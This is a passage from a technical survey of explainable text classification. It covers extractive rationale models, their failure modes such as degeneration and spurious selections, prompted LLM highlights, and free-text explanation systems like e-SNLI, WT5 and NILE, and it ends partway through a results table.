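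The gains in task performance were smaller. Across five datasets from the *ERASER* benchmark, the bottleneck scored 0.4 to 2.2 points higher than that length penalty, and 0.4 to 7 points lower than a model given the full text. At test time the bottleneck model selects a fixed share of every text, so with π at 0.2 it selects four sentences from a twenty-sentence article even if only one matters.

Paranjape and colleagues report that human rationales for a quarter of the training examples can close the remaining gap with the full-text model. The gap nearly closed on two datasets. The score rose from 84.7 to 88.8 on FEVER, where the full-text model scored 89.5, and from 62.1 to 66.4 on MultiRC, where the full-text model scored 66.8. But on film reviews the score reached only 85.4, compared with 91.0 for the full-text model, and on BoolQ it fell from 65.2 to 63.4.

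### Training the parts separately

Differentiable masks make joint training easier, but the generator and the predictor still have to learn from each other. Jain and colleagues avoid this with FRESH, which trains its models one after the other:

1. A support model learns the task from full texts. Its only purpose is to produce an importance score for each word, from its attention weights or gradients, for example.
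2. An extractor turns the scores into a rationale of fixed length. It can simply take the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring passage, or it can be a network trained to imitate that choice.
3. A new classifier learns the task from the extracted words alone.

No step requires sampling a mask, so training doesn't need REINFORCE and has no penalty weights to tune. The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the support model either. If the attention weights are misleading, the extractor will choose worse words and the new classifier will be less accurate, but the classifier will still receive only those words from the text.

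The table gives the macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the labels) that Jain and colleagues measured for the best variant of each method.

| Dataset | Words kept | Full text | REINFORCE | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
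| Movies (film reviews) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH came close to the full-text model on three of the five datasets, and its results varied less between runs. Its lead over the jointly trained models is harder to interpret. Those models tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the models' rationales to the required length at test time, which the predictors had not been trained to handle.

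HardKuma's scores look especially doubtful. Jain and colleagues trained only the top two layers of BERT, and they warn that blanking out words may work badly in that case. When Paranjape and colleagues combined HardKuma with BERT, it outperformed ordinary binary masks under the same length penalty by 2.4 points on film reviews and 1.6 on FEVER.

FRESH accepts any importance scores, so its accuracy depends on the scoring method. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) compared several methods and found that DeepLift and a scaled form of attention worked best. With DeepLift, the classifier scored 97.1 on Yelp reviews, slightly above the 96.9 of a model given the full text.

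Jain and colleagues also asked people to predict labels from the rationales. They showed rationales from 100 film reviews to three readers each, who judged whether the review was positive. The majority answer was right for 92 per cent of FRESH's unbroken passages, 88 per cent of those from Lei and colleagues' model, and 84 per cent of randomly chosen passages of the same length. Film reviews seem to repeat their verdict often enough that readers can identify it from almost any long passage. On MultiRC, the figures were 69 per cent for FRESH, 57 per cent for Lei and colleagues' model, and 65 per cent for random passages. Readers found unbroken passages easier to read than scattered words, which supports the penalty on switches.

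### Passing a larger model's selections to a smaller one

Even with better gradients, joint training is difficult because the generator needs a competent predictor to learn which words are useful, while the predictor needs useful words to become competent. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) call this a "chicken and egg" problem and argue that it is worse for small networks. Their method, REKD, first trains a large generator and predictor (the teacher), then uses them to guide a smaller pair (the student).

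The student and teacher both use straight-through Gumbel-softmax masks. The student's own loss is its prediction error plus a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the rationale's length and a target length, which penalizes rationales equally for being too short or too long. A second loss compares the student with the teacher by measuring the KL divergence between their keep-or-drop probabilities for each word and between their predicted labels. The first loss has a weight of 0.3 and the second 0.7.

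The temperature applies to both losses and falls from 5 to 0.1 during training. The student therefore learns to match a smoothed version of the teacher's distribution at first, and later a sharper version that is close to a definite choice.

Dai and Goebel tested REKD on IMDB film reviews, using rationales that made up about 10 per cent of the text. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs.

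| Network | Full text | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (teacher) | 91.4 | 91.2 | – |
| BERT Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| BERT Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |

Both small student networks did better with a teacher and a tenth of the text than with the full text and no teacher. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's rationales contain predictive patterns the small networks don't find by themselves. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't include a small network that reads full texts and learns from a teacher's predictions. The small networks also lost at most 1.4 points when they had to find rationales on their own, so finding them was not much of an obstacle on this dataset.

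The evidence for copying selections is much stronger for images, where the method selects patches instead of words. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the smallest network was 79.7 per cent accurate without a teacher and 93.6 per cent accurate with one. Its accuracy was 93.0 per cent when it copied only the teacher's selections and 65 per cent when it copied only the teacher's predictions. Dai and Goebel did not repeat this comparison on text.

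They judge rationales solely by prediction accuracy at a given rationale length, and they reject agreement with human highlights as an objective standard. In their example, a model diagnoses cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. The name is a good rationale even though it is a bad reason for a diagnosis, because it shows readers that they shouldn't trust the model. Measuring accuracy can also miss this problem, since a model that relies on the hospital name can still be accurate on biased test data.

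### What the architecture guarantees

All these methods make the prediction from z ⊙ x, where ⊙ blanks out every word whose mask value is 0, so unselected words cannot enter the predictor. If two texts give the same mask and have the same words in the selected places, the predictor's output is identical for both. For example, suppose the generator selects "the story never fails to surprise" from the film sentence. If changing "flat" to "superb" leaves this selection unchanged, the predicted probability of "positive" also stays the same, however complicated the predictor is.

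This works only if the blanking happens before the network mixes the words. After a few layers of BERT, the vector for "surprise" can contain information about every other word in the sentence, so blanking its neighbours at that stage may not remove their information. Dai and Goebel therefore replace unselected words with zeros at the predictor's input. Paranjape and colleagues apply the mask in every layer, but their masks are only approximately binary during training, so some of the unselected text still reaches the predictor until the model switches to a strict selection at test time.

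In question answering, the mask applies only to the passage. The predictor always receives the full question and, on datasets such as MultiRC, the proposed answer. If it can predict the label from those alone, the guarantee still holds, but the highlighted text does not explain the prediction.

The guarantee also doesn't mean that every selected word mattered. A predictor that reacts only to "surprise" could receive all six words and ignore the other five. The predictor can use only the words in the rationale, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their classifier uses those words.

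The guarantee also covers only the new classifier. If someone builds FRESH from an existing film classifier, the explanations are for FRESH's predictor, not the original. Brinner and Zarrieß's method explains an existing classifier by optimising a mask for one text at a time, but that classifier made its prediction from the whole text.

Most importantly, the generator reads the whole input. If "flat" becomes "superb", it may also select "the acting is superb", and the prediction can change because of a word outside the original rationale. Jain and colleagues claim faithfulness only with respect to the predictor, and they concede that FRESH cannot readily explain why it selected one rationale rather than another. A generator could even infer the label and encode it in its choice of words, even though the predictor sees only the selected words.

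## Where extractive rationales go wrong

Suppose a generator selects one comma from every positive film review and one full stop from every negative one. The predictor receives only the punctuation mark, but it learns that a comma means "positive" and a full stop means "negative". Its predictions are then as accurate as the generator's own classification of the reviews. For a review that contains "The acting is flat, but the story never fails to surprise", the rationale is a comma. A reader can't learn from it why the review was classified as positive, because negative reviews contain commas too.

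*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls this failure "degeneration", in which the rationale encodes the label through trivial details such as punctuation or position. In the paper's simplest example, the generator selects the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other.

### Why training permits a code

Joint training minimises the prediction error plus penalties on the rationale's length and on breaks in it. Selecting a single comma in the middle of a review adds a penalty of λ₁ + 2λ₂, while selecting the six words "the story never fails to surprise" adds 6λ₁ + 2λ₂. When λ₂ is twice λ₁, as in Lei and colleagues' work on beer reviews, the penalty is 5λ₁ for the comma and 10λ₁ for the phrase. If the predictor is equally accurate with either, the comma gives the lower total loss. No term in the loss depends on the words left out,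 so leaving out all the evidence carries no penalty.

Training can reach such a code by accident. The generator's first selections are close to random, and a dash may appear more often in its selections from negative reviews. The predictor learns this pattern. The generator then gets a lower error when it selects dashes from negative reviews, so it selects them more often. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, show a beer review for which the original design selects only "-" and correctly predicts a negative rating for smell. Their method selects a passage that includes "stale cereal grains dominate".

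They attribute part of the problem to the predictor learning too fast. When they varied the two learning rates, the rationales were best with the predictor's rate at about a fifth of the generator's.

Lei and colleagues' good results on beer reviews may be partly due to the task, which was to predict a rating on a continuous scale. Yu and colleagues argue that ratings give the generator more detailed feedback than two labels do, which makes a code less likely. In their re-implementation of the 2016 model, which selected 10 per cent of the words, 90.1 per cent of the selections were correct when the model predicted ratings, compared with 86.1 per cent when it predicted positive or negative labels.

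### A third player for the leftover words

If the rationale is a comma, the rest of the review still gives the label away. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The generator has to keep the ordinary predictor accurate while making the complement predictor fail. An extra term in its cost enforces this:

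L_g = max(0, L_p − L_c + h)

where L_p is the predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss, and h is a margin that the researcher sets. Take a margin of 0.5. With the comma code, both networks predict well, so the losses might be 0.05 and 0.10, and the extra cost is 0.45. If the rationale contains the actual praise, the losses might be 0.10 and 0.65, and the extra cost is zero.

The same researchers tried a generator that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses it to choose words. This makes a code easier to form because the generator already has the label to pass on. The table gives their results on beer appearance, where a model given the full text was 87.6 per cent accurate.

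| Model | Accuracy, 10% of words | Precision, 10% of words | Recall, 20% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator and predictor | 82.1 | 86.1 | 80.0 |
| Original with third player | 83.5 | 86.5 | 85.2 |
| Label-first generator | 87.1 | 68.4 | 59.6 |
| Label-first with third player | 86.2 | 85.7 | 79.4 |

The label-first generator without a third player was the most accurate model but had by far the worst rationales, so anyone who compared the models by accuracy would have picked it.

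Training with the third player still leaves a good deal of evidence outside the rationale. In a harder test, Yu and colleagues used only the sentences about appearance and limited rationales to about eight words. The complement predictor was 85.8 per cent accurate using the words that the label-first generator left out. Adding the third player to training reduced this to 73.6 per cent, well above the 51.3 per cent it scored when the rationale was the whole text. People who saw only the left-out words guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent for the words left out by the original model.

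### Giving the predictor knowledge of the full text

Another group of repairs uses information from the full text to train the predictor, so that it is less likely to rely on punctuation. In DMR (2021), a teacher network first learns the task from full texts. Training then pulls the predictor's output towards the teacher's, and the internal representation of the rationale towards that of the full text. A2R (2021) adds a second predictor that reads every word, weighted by attention, and training penalises disagreement between the two.

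Liu and colleagues object that the predictor still learns mostly from whatever an untrained generator selects. In FR, the generator and predictor share one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors. The encoder first processes the full text, and a small output layer uses the resulting vectors to select words. The encoder then processes only those words, and a second output layer predicts the label. The prediction step still has no direct access to unselected words, but the encoder's weights have been trained on full texts.

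They also offer a proof, in which a word is uninformative if adding it to any part of the text leaves the probability of the label unchanged. At the optimum, they argue, such words do not change the shared encoder's internal state. The predictor then gives the same output for every rationale made only of uninformative words, so the generator can't use commas and full stops as a code for the label. They acknowledge that the proof covers only an idealised model that fits the data perfectly. In one step, they also infer that the generator makes the same selection whenever the predictor gives the same output. That doesn't follow, because two different selections can lead to the same prediction.

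The experiments are more convincing than the proof. The table shows how well each method's selections agreed with human highlights (F1) at similar lengths.

| Method | Beer: appearance | Beer: smell | Beer: palate | Hotel: location | Hotel: service | Hotel: cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| DMR | 70.7 | 59.3 | 52.0 | 53.1 | 43.3 | 33.7 |
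| A2R | 72.5 | 63.2 | 57.4 | 43.1 | 37.2 | 33.3 |
| FR | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |

DMR and A2R did worse than the original on palate, so access to the full text doesn't help by itself. (A2R is a re-implementation here, altered to select single words.)

Liu and colleagues then deliberately trained the generator to signal the label with a code, selecting the first word of a text for one label and skipping it for the other. They stopped once this code was right about 75 per cent of the time, and started joint training from there. On the palate data, the original design reached 87.6 per cent accuracy, but its agreement with human highlights was only 8.8. FR reached 84.8 per cent accuracy and an agreement score of 51.0. Sharing the encoder therefore gave strong protection against a code that the original design kept using, although FR's agreement score was still 16 points below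 its usual 67.0.

### Selecting words that merely go with the label

A rationale can be taken word for word from the input and still be the wrong evidence. In one positive hotel review, people marked "comfortable" as the evidence for cleanliness. The FR model predicted the right label but selected passages about breakfast and friendly staff.

The objective encourages this kind of spurious selection. Minimising the prediction error amounts to maximising the mutual information between the rationale Z and the label Y:

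I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the rationale is known. Suppose half of all hotels get a good rating for cleanliness, so H(Y) is 1 bit. If "friendly staff" makes a good rating 90 per cent likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. If "tidy room" makes it 85 per cent likely, 0.61 bits remain. The objective prefers "friendly staff", although friendliness has nothing to do with cleaning.

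In 2020, Chang and colleagues proposed invariant rationalization, which looks for words whose relation to the label stays the same across groups of texts. Friendly staff might correlate with clean rooms in one group of hotels but not in another. Such methods address correlations already in the data.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu et al., 2025) argues that the generator can create such correlations even when the data are clean. Suppose every beer review contains a full stop and half of the reviews are positive. A full stop then carries no information about the label. But if a half-trained generator selects a full stop from 60 per cent of the positive reviews and 20 per cent of the negative ones, three quarters of the selected full stops come from positive reviews. The predictor receives only the selected words, so a full stop in its input is evidence of a positive review.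 In the paper's notation, training estimates P(Y|Z, g), where g is the generator, but researchers have treated the result as P(Y|Z). Correlations created by the generator also explain how degeneration starts.

As evidence, Liu and colleagues trained a generator with only the penalties on length and breaks, so that it picked about 10 per cent of each review regardless of the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, so they contained little sentiment. But the high accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, which weakens the argument. If the first predictor had learned a code in the generator's choices, that code should also work on new reviews, because the same generator selects from them. The predictor may instead have memorised its training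 fragments.

Their remedy, A2I, adds an attacker that selects words to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from any negative review. If the predictor relies on "wonderful aroma", the attacker will rarely find that phrase in a negative review. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. The attacker learns to select words that flip the predicted label.
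2. The generator and predictor train as usual, and the predictor also learns to answer 50–50 on whatever the attacker selected.

Mixed reviews are a difficulty, because the attacker can pick genuine praise from a negative review and the predictor then learns to treat that praise as neutral. Liu and colleagues calculate where the predictor ends up. If a share a of positive reviews and a share b of negative reviews contain a phrase of praise, its probability of "positive" settles at

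1 − b / (2a + 2b)

With a at 0.8 and b at 0.2, this probability is 0.90. Assuming that praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, it can't fall below 0.75, so the predictor still gets the label right. But the same formula applies to a code. If the generator selects full stops from all positive reviews, the probability is still 0.75, because every review contains a full stop and a and b are both 1. In this calculation, the attacker weakens the code without making it useless. Real evidence has an advantage because its probability can come close to 1.

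A2I raised agreement with human highlights in all twelve text settings when added to the original design, and in all twelve when added to FR. The largest gain over the original design was on hotel service, from 33.5 to 47.1. On beer appearance with 10 per cent of the words, the original design improved from 48.8 to 57.8 and FR from 50.8 to 57.7. The text experiments used a single random seed, which is a weakness because results in this field vary so much between runs, but 24 gains out of 24 are unlikely to be luck. A trained attacker succeeded at a high rate without A2I's extra instruction to the predictor, but only about 50 per cent of the time with it, which is no better than chance.

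Another 2025 proposal, which Liu and colleagues cite, replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with the norm (the length) of the vector in the network's final layer. The generator therefore no longer gets its feedback from how well the words predict the label.

### When the generator decides the label

These repairs are meant to make the selected words informative, but they don't determine which module makes the decision. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) build a counterexample in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text and decides the label. A selector then picks the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative. A second classifier learns to recover the label from the number of selected words. The model has the generator-and-predictor structure and is as accurate as the first classifier, but its rationale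 only encodes the label and doesn't explain the decision.

A complement predictor doesn't rule this out. The selector can output all the informative words plus the one-or-two-word signal, and the second classifier can use only the signal. The signal is also harder to spot in the longer rationale.

In a second, more troubling version, the selector picks the three most positive words in the text if the first classifier predicts "positive", and the three most negative words otherwise. For the film sentence, it might include "surprise" among the three. This rationale looks reasonable, but the first classifier could have based its prediction on anything, such as the director's name. A single neural generator could learn to imitate the first two steps, and its architecture would not reveal this. Yu and colleagues' label-first generator is explicitly of this type.

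*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes the problem as a mismatch between two kinds of attribution. Causal attribution identifies the steps that led to the output. Social attribution is what people infer from an explanation when they treat it as they would a person's behaviour. Readers of a highlight assume that the model selected the evidence before reaching a decision. If the model decided first and selected words to match, the highlight can be an accurate part of the causal chain and still mislead them. The paper therefore proposes "aligned faithfulness", which requires the real chain of decisions to match the one people expect.

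As a remedy, Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different causal chain, in which highlights explain why the model chose one label over another. They favour producing rationales after the prediction, whereas Zheng and colleagues want the selector to first collect evidence for every label without bias and leave the decision to the classifier. Either order could give an honest explanation, provided readers know which one the model follows.

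Zheng and colleagues trained a REINFORCE model and a HardKuma model on film-review sentences, then replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". They kept only the replacements that left the prediction unchanged. The rationale still changed in 22.6 per cent of cases for REINFORCE and 33.5 per cent for HardKuma. With HardKuma, over 70 per cent of these changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge could not learn the pattern from ten examples of a model's selections. They matched rationales to sentences correctly in 45 of 80 cases, where guessing would give about 40. These results show that the generators are unstable and hard to understand, but not that they decide the label as in the counterexample, because a generator that doesn't decide the label could be just as unstable.

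Unselected words can still affect the prediction, because the generator reads every word when choosing which ones to pass to the predictor. The usual defense of extractive rationales is that unselected words are guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction, which Liu and colleagues call a "certification of exclusion". This guarantee holds for the predictor but not for the whole model.

The rationale is a complete record of the text that the predictor received. If it contains a passage that supports the label, a person can check the label against that passage. The architecture alone does not show that the model chose the label because of these words. An independent classifier trained on full texts can help detect crude codes, because it will do badly on a rationale made of punctuation. It would not detect the three-word version, because the selected words do support the label.

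### Highlights from prompted language models

A large language model can produce a highlight on request, without a separate generator or predictor. Because it reads the whole text when it answers, with no mask, even the limited exclusion guarantee is lost. The highlight is an additional output that may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested five models on e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, a set of short biographies in which the task is to name the person's medical occupation. They asked each model to pick as many words as people had marked. GPT-4 Turbo agreed best with the human highlights, with F1 scores of 52.5, 43.2 and 60.8 on the three datasets, compared with 26.5, 33.9 and 22.0 for random words. Llama-3-8B scored 43.1, 28.8 and 60.0, which is below chance on FEVER.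 In this part of the study, the models had to justify the correct label even if they would have given a different answer.

To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the highlighted words and counted how often the model's answer changed. The test hardly worked at first because Llama-2 and Mistral gave much the same answers on e-SNLI and FEVER whatever the input, and masking every word changed at most 1.7 per cent of them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the three open models on each task. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed for Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning. Input×Gradient, an attribution method, scores each word by its vector and by how sensitive the output is to that vector.

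| Masked words | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own highlight | 22.3 | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| Input×Gradient | 46.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 |
| Human highlight | 51.0 | 18.0 | 22.3 |
| Random words | 28.3 | 8.7 | 0.9 |
| All words | 81.3 | 29.7 | 73.2 |

Input×Gradient beat the prompted highlights for all three open models on all three datasets. On e-SNLI, Llama-3's and Mistral's highlights did worse than random words. However, fine-tuning taught the models to give labels, not explanations, and may have damaged the highlights. Llama-3's agreement with people on e-SNLI fell from 43.1 to 30.0 after fine-tuning. On MedicalBios, where the models did well without fine-tuning, masking the highlights from the original Llama-3 changed 36.9 per cent of its answers, while masking those from Input×Gradient changed 28.8 per cent. For the original Llama-2 and Mistral, masking the Input×Gradient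 highlights changed more answers.

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion about prompted highlights. It tested Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B without fine-tuning. How closely the models' highlights matched human ones depended heavily on the task. Cohen's κ was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film-review sentences and between 0.12 and 0.48 for news articles about forced labour. For evidence about climate claims it was only 0.12 to 0.24, but agreement between human annotators was itself only 0.36.

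To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words step by step on the film and forced-labour tasks and tracked how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. Masking the models' own highlights caused an early drop at least as steep as masking human highlights, and steeper than masking the words ranked highest by two attribution methods. Part of this advantage comes from the procedure, because they ordered the highlighted words by searching for those whose removal hurt the prediction most, while the attribution methods used their own rankings. When they masked the same highlights in random order, the early drop was much less pronounced. The attribution methods also gave some of their top scores to formatting, such as the marker for the start of a text, which a model needs to work but which isn't a reason for its answer.

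The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A model's highlight can contain words that strongly affect its answer, as Brandl and Eberle's search shows, and still do worse as a whole than an attribution method given the same number of words. Neither study tested an open model with more than 12 billion parameters, and Fayyaz and colleagues expect that larger models might explain themselves better.

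The older architecture also remains competitive at finding the words people mark. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two worked examples and asked it for rationales on the beer reviews. Its scores for agreement with human highlights were between 15.7 and 20.6, and fine-tuning on the labels raised them to between 50.4 and 60.2. FR with A2I, a far smaller network, scored between 57.7 and 66.9 when it selected about 10 per cent of the words. The gap largely closed on hotel reviews, where Llama with two examples scored 51.6, 48.3 and 41.1 for location, service and cleanliness, and the smaller network scored 57.3, 47.7 and 39.4.

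## How models write free-text explanations

Highlighting the word "fantastic" can't show that nothing negates it. In other tasks, the reason depends on knowledge that isn't in the input, so no highlight can express it. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) uses the example "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence", where "they" means the government because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters.

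Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, measured how much written explanations can help a model answer questions. They had people highlight the important words in multiple-choice commonsense questions and explain the right answer in their own words. BERT answered 63.8 per cent of the questions correctly without help, 70.0 per cent with the highlights and 89.8 per cent with the written explanations. But the people knew the right answer, and 58 per cent of their explanations contained it. When the researchers used only explanations that shared no word with any answer choice, accuracy was 67.6 per cent. Much of the gain from written explanations may therefore come from naming the answer.

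### Which comes first, the label or the explanation

For an input x, a system has to produce a label y and an explanation e. Their joint probability can be split in two ways:

p(y, e|x) = p(y|x) · p(e|x, y)

p(y, e|x) = p(e|x) · p(y|x, e)

The first line describes a system that predicts and then explains, and the second describes one that explains and then predicts. In a stricter version of the second, the classifier receives only the explanation, so the last term becomes p(y|e). A single network can also generate the label and the explanation as one sequence, from left to right, so it follows the first line if the label comes first and the second if the explanation does.

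The two lines are mathematically equal, but they can lead to different answers because a program usually commits to its most likely first output before it continues. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the sentence about flat acting and a surprising story:

| Explanation | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The praise for the story outweighs the complaint. | positive | 0.30 |
| The surprises make up for the acting. | positive | 0.25 |
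| The flat acting spoils the film. | negative | 0.45 |

If the model predicts first, it chooses "positive", which has a total probability of 0.55. If it explains first, it chooses the third explanation, which is the most likely, and then has to answer "negative".

The order also determines whether the explanation can influence the label. When the model produces the label first, the explanation can't change it, though learning to explain can still affect the labels if both tasks train the same weights. When the explanation comes first and the classifier receives it along with the input, the explanation can change the label, but the classifier may not use it.

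Passing on only the explanation removes that option, and any two inputs with the same explanation then get the same label. This resembles the masks of extractive rationales and has a similar weakness. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that a network trained to write the explanation for the correct label must first work out the label. It can then encode the label in its wording, much as an extractive generator can encode it in the words it selects.

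### e-SNLI, CoS-E and WT5

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first large training set for abstractive rationales by adding explanations to about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and is labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" are labelled as a contradiction, with the explanation that holding a stick means using one's hands.

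The 6,325 crowd workers saw the label, highlighted the important words and then wrote an explanation that used at least half of those words. They wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair. Of the explanations, 11 per cent followed an empty template, such as "[whole premise] implies [whole hypothesis]", so the researchers had them rewritten. In a sample of 1,000, the researchers still found an error rate of about 10 per cent overall and nearly 20 per cent for entailment.

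One reason to collect explanations was that labels are easy to guess from superficial clues. A network that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of the first 100 test labels right. A similar network trained to write explanations from the hypothesis alone wrote about 7 correct ones.

Camburu and colleagues then tried both orders. Their predict-then-explain model turned each sentence into a vector, predicted the label from the two vectors and gave the label to a second network, which wrote the explanation. The training loss was

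L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

with α set to 0.6. Accuracy was 83.96 per cent, compared with 84.01 per cent for the same classifier without explanations. But when the label was right, only 35 per cent of the explanations were correct. The explain-then-predict model, which predicted from the explanation alone, was 81.7 per cent accurate, and 64 per cent of its explanations were correct.

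This comparison doesn't show that explaining first produces better explanations. The researchers chose the predict-then-explain model's settings for label accuracy alone. The explain-then-predict model also had an attention mechanism, and only 50 per cent of its explanations were correct without attention.

For CoS-E, Rajani and colleagues collected one explanation for each of 8,560 three-choice questions, and later for 10,962 questions from a harder five-choice version. In their system, CAGE, a GPT language model writes an explanation from the question and choices, and BERT then chooses an answer using the question and the explanation. CAGE raised accuracy on the three-choice validation questions from 63.8 to 72.6 per cent.

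The gain disappeared on the five-choice test questions, where CAGE scored 55.7 per cent and BERT alone 56.7 per cent. One question asked where to store spare linens near your socks. The generated explanation contained the right answer, a dresser drawer, but BERT chose another. An explanation generated before the answer can influence it only if the classifier can use the explanation.

Rajani and colleagues also tried giving the language model the answer before it wrote an explanation. Its explanations were often identical to those it wrote without the answer, or differed only in word order. People who saw only the explanation guessed the answer 42 per cent of the time, whether or not the model had seen the answer, compared with 52 per cent for the explanations in CoS-E.

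WT5 replaced these two-part designs with a single network. Narang and colleagues started from T5, a pretrained model that turns one text into another, and changed only the training text. If the input begins with "explain sentiment:", the model learns to write a label and an explanation, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without "explain", it learns to write only the label, so the training data can mix examples with and without explanations.

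The larger version, with 11 billion parameters, was 92.3 per cent accurate on e-SNLI. Crowd workers judged that 90 per cent of its explanations supported the predicted label, compared with 78 per cent of the explanations in the dataset. When trained with all the labels but only 100 explanations, it still beat the best earlier system at matching the reference explanations. After training on e-SNLI explanations, it could also explain labels for MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts and no explanations of its own. Raters accepted 82 per cent of those explanations. Narang and colleagues caution that the model could still be making up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

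In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) used a smaller T5 to compare a network that writes both label and explanation with one that writes explanations without being given a label. They trained a separate classifier on human explanations and tested how often it recovered the correct label. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

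| Dataset | Human explanation and input | Human explanation alone | Explanation from joint network | Explanation from label-free network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 98.7 | 97.7 | 90.5 | 89.1 |
| CoS-E, three choices | 90.4 | 84.8 | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| CoS-E, five choices | 80.8 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 45.5 |

The first two columns show how much performance drops when the classifier receives only the explanation. The drop is small for e-SNLI, where annotators were asked to write explanations that make sense on their own. It is much larger for CoS-E. For example, one CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. A classifier that sees only this explanation has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without knowing the question.

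Explanations from the joint network pointed to the correct label more often, which Wiegreffe and colleagues take as evidence that training on labels improves explanations. However, a network that has learned the labels can also state a label in its explanation, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning.

Adding generated explanations to the input made a classifier less accurate. On the three-choice questions, accuracy fell by 6.2 points with the joint network's explanations and by 12.1 points with the other network's. CAGE had gained almost nine points on the same dataset, probably because its classifier trained on generated explanations and could learn how much weight to give them. Wiegreffe and colleagues' classifier had trained on human explanations, which are more reliable.

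### NILE: one explanation for every label

Kumar and Talukdar wanted the explanation to affect the label, without the writer having to decide the label first. NILE therefore has three writers, one for each label. Each is a copy of the language model GPT-2 that has trained only on explanations for its own label, and it always argues for that label. For the adult with the stick, the three texts might be:

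- entailment: "A person who holds a stick is empty-handed."
- neutral: "Not every adult dressed in black is walking away."
- contradiction: "A person who holds a stick is not empty-handed."

A second network, RoBERTa, scores the texts, and NILE outputs the label with the highest score together with its explanation. In the simplest version, each label's score depends only on its own text. Another version also uses the fact that a false argument for entailment is evidence of contradiction. It gives each text t one score for the evidence in favour of its claim, F(t), and one for the evidence against, A(t). The score for contradiction is then

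log(exp(F(t_contradiction)) + exp(A(t_entailment)))

Suppose F(t_contradiction) is 2 and A(t_entailment) is 3, because people who hold sticks are not empty-handed. The contradiction score is then 3.31. If the contradiction writer had produced nonsense and F(t_contradiction) were −1, the score would still be 3.02. The entailment score uses the same calculation with the roles reversed. The neutral score uses only the neutral text, because evidence against "neutral" doesn't favour either of the other labels.

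NILE's scoring network usually takes the premise and hypothesis as input along with the explanations, which makes another shortcut possible. Explanations for different labels tend to have different forms. For example, "not every" is typical of neutral ones. The network could identify the label from the form and check whether the sentence pair fits that label, ignoring the explanation's content. To prevent this, Kumar and Talukdar also train it on mismatched examples. For a contradiction pair, it has to score the pair's own contradiction explanation above contradiction explanations written for other pairs.

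"NILE: Natural Language Inference with Faithful Natural Language Explanations" compares NILE with an explain-then-predict system and with an ordinary classifier that picks a label and then shows the explanation from that label's generator. All the systems were trained on SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI builds on. Human judges checked the explanations for the first 100 examples from SNLI and MNLI.

| System | SNLI accuracy | Correct explanations (SNLI) | MNLI accuracy | Correct explanations (MNLI) |
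|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain, then predict from the explanation | 86.2 | 71.2 | 56.1 | 22.7 |
| Ordinary classifier, then matching text | 91.5 | 81.4 | 79.3 | 47.7 |
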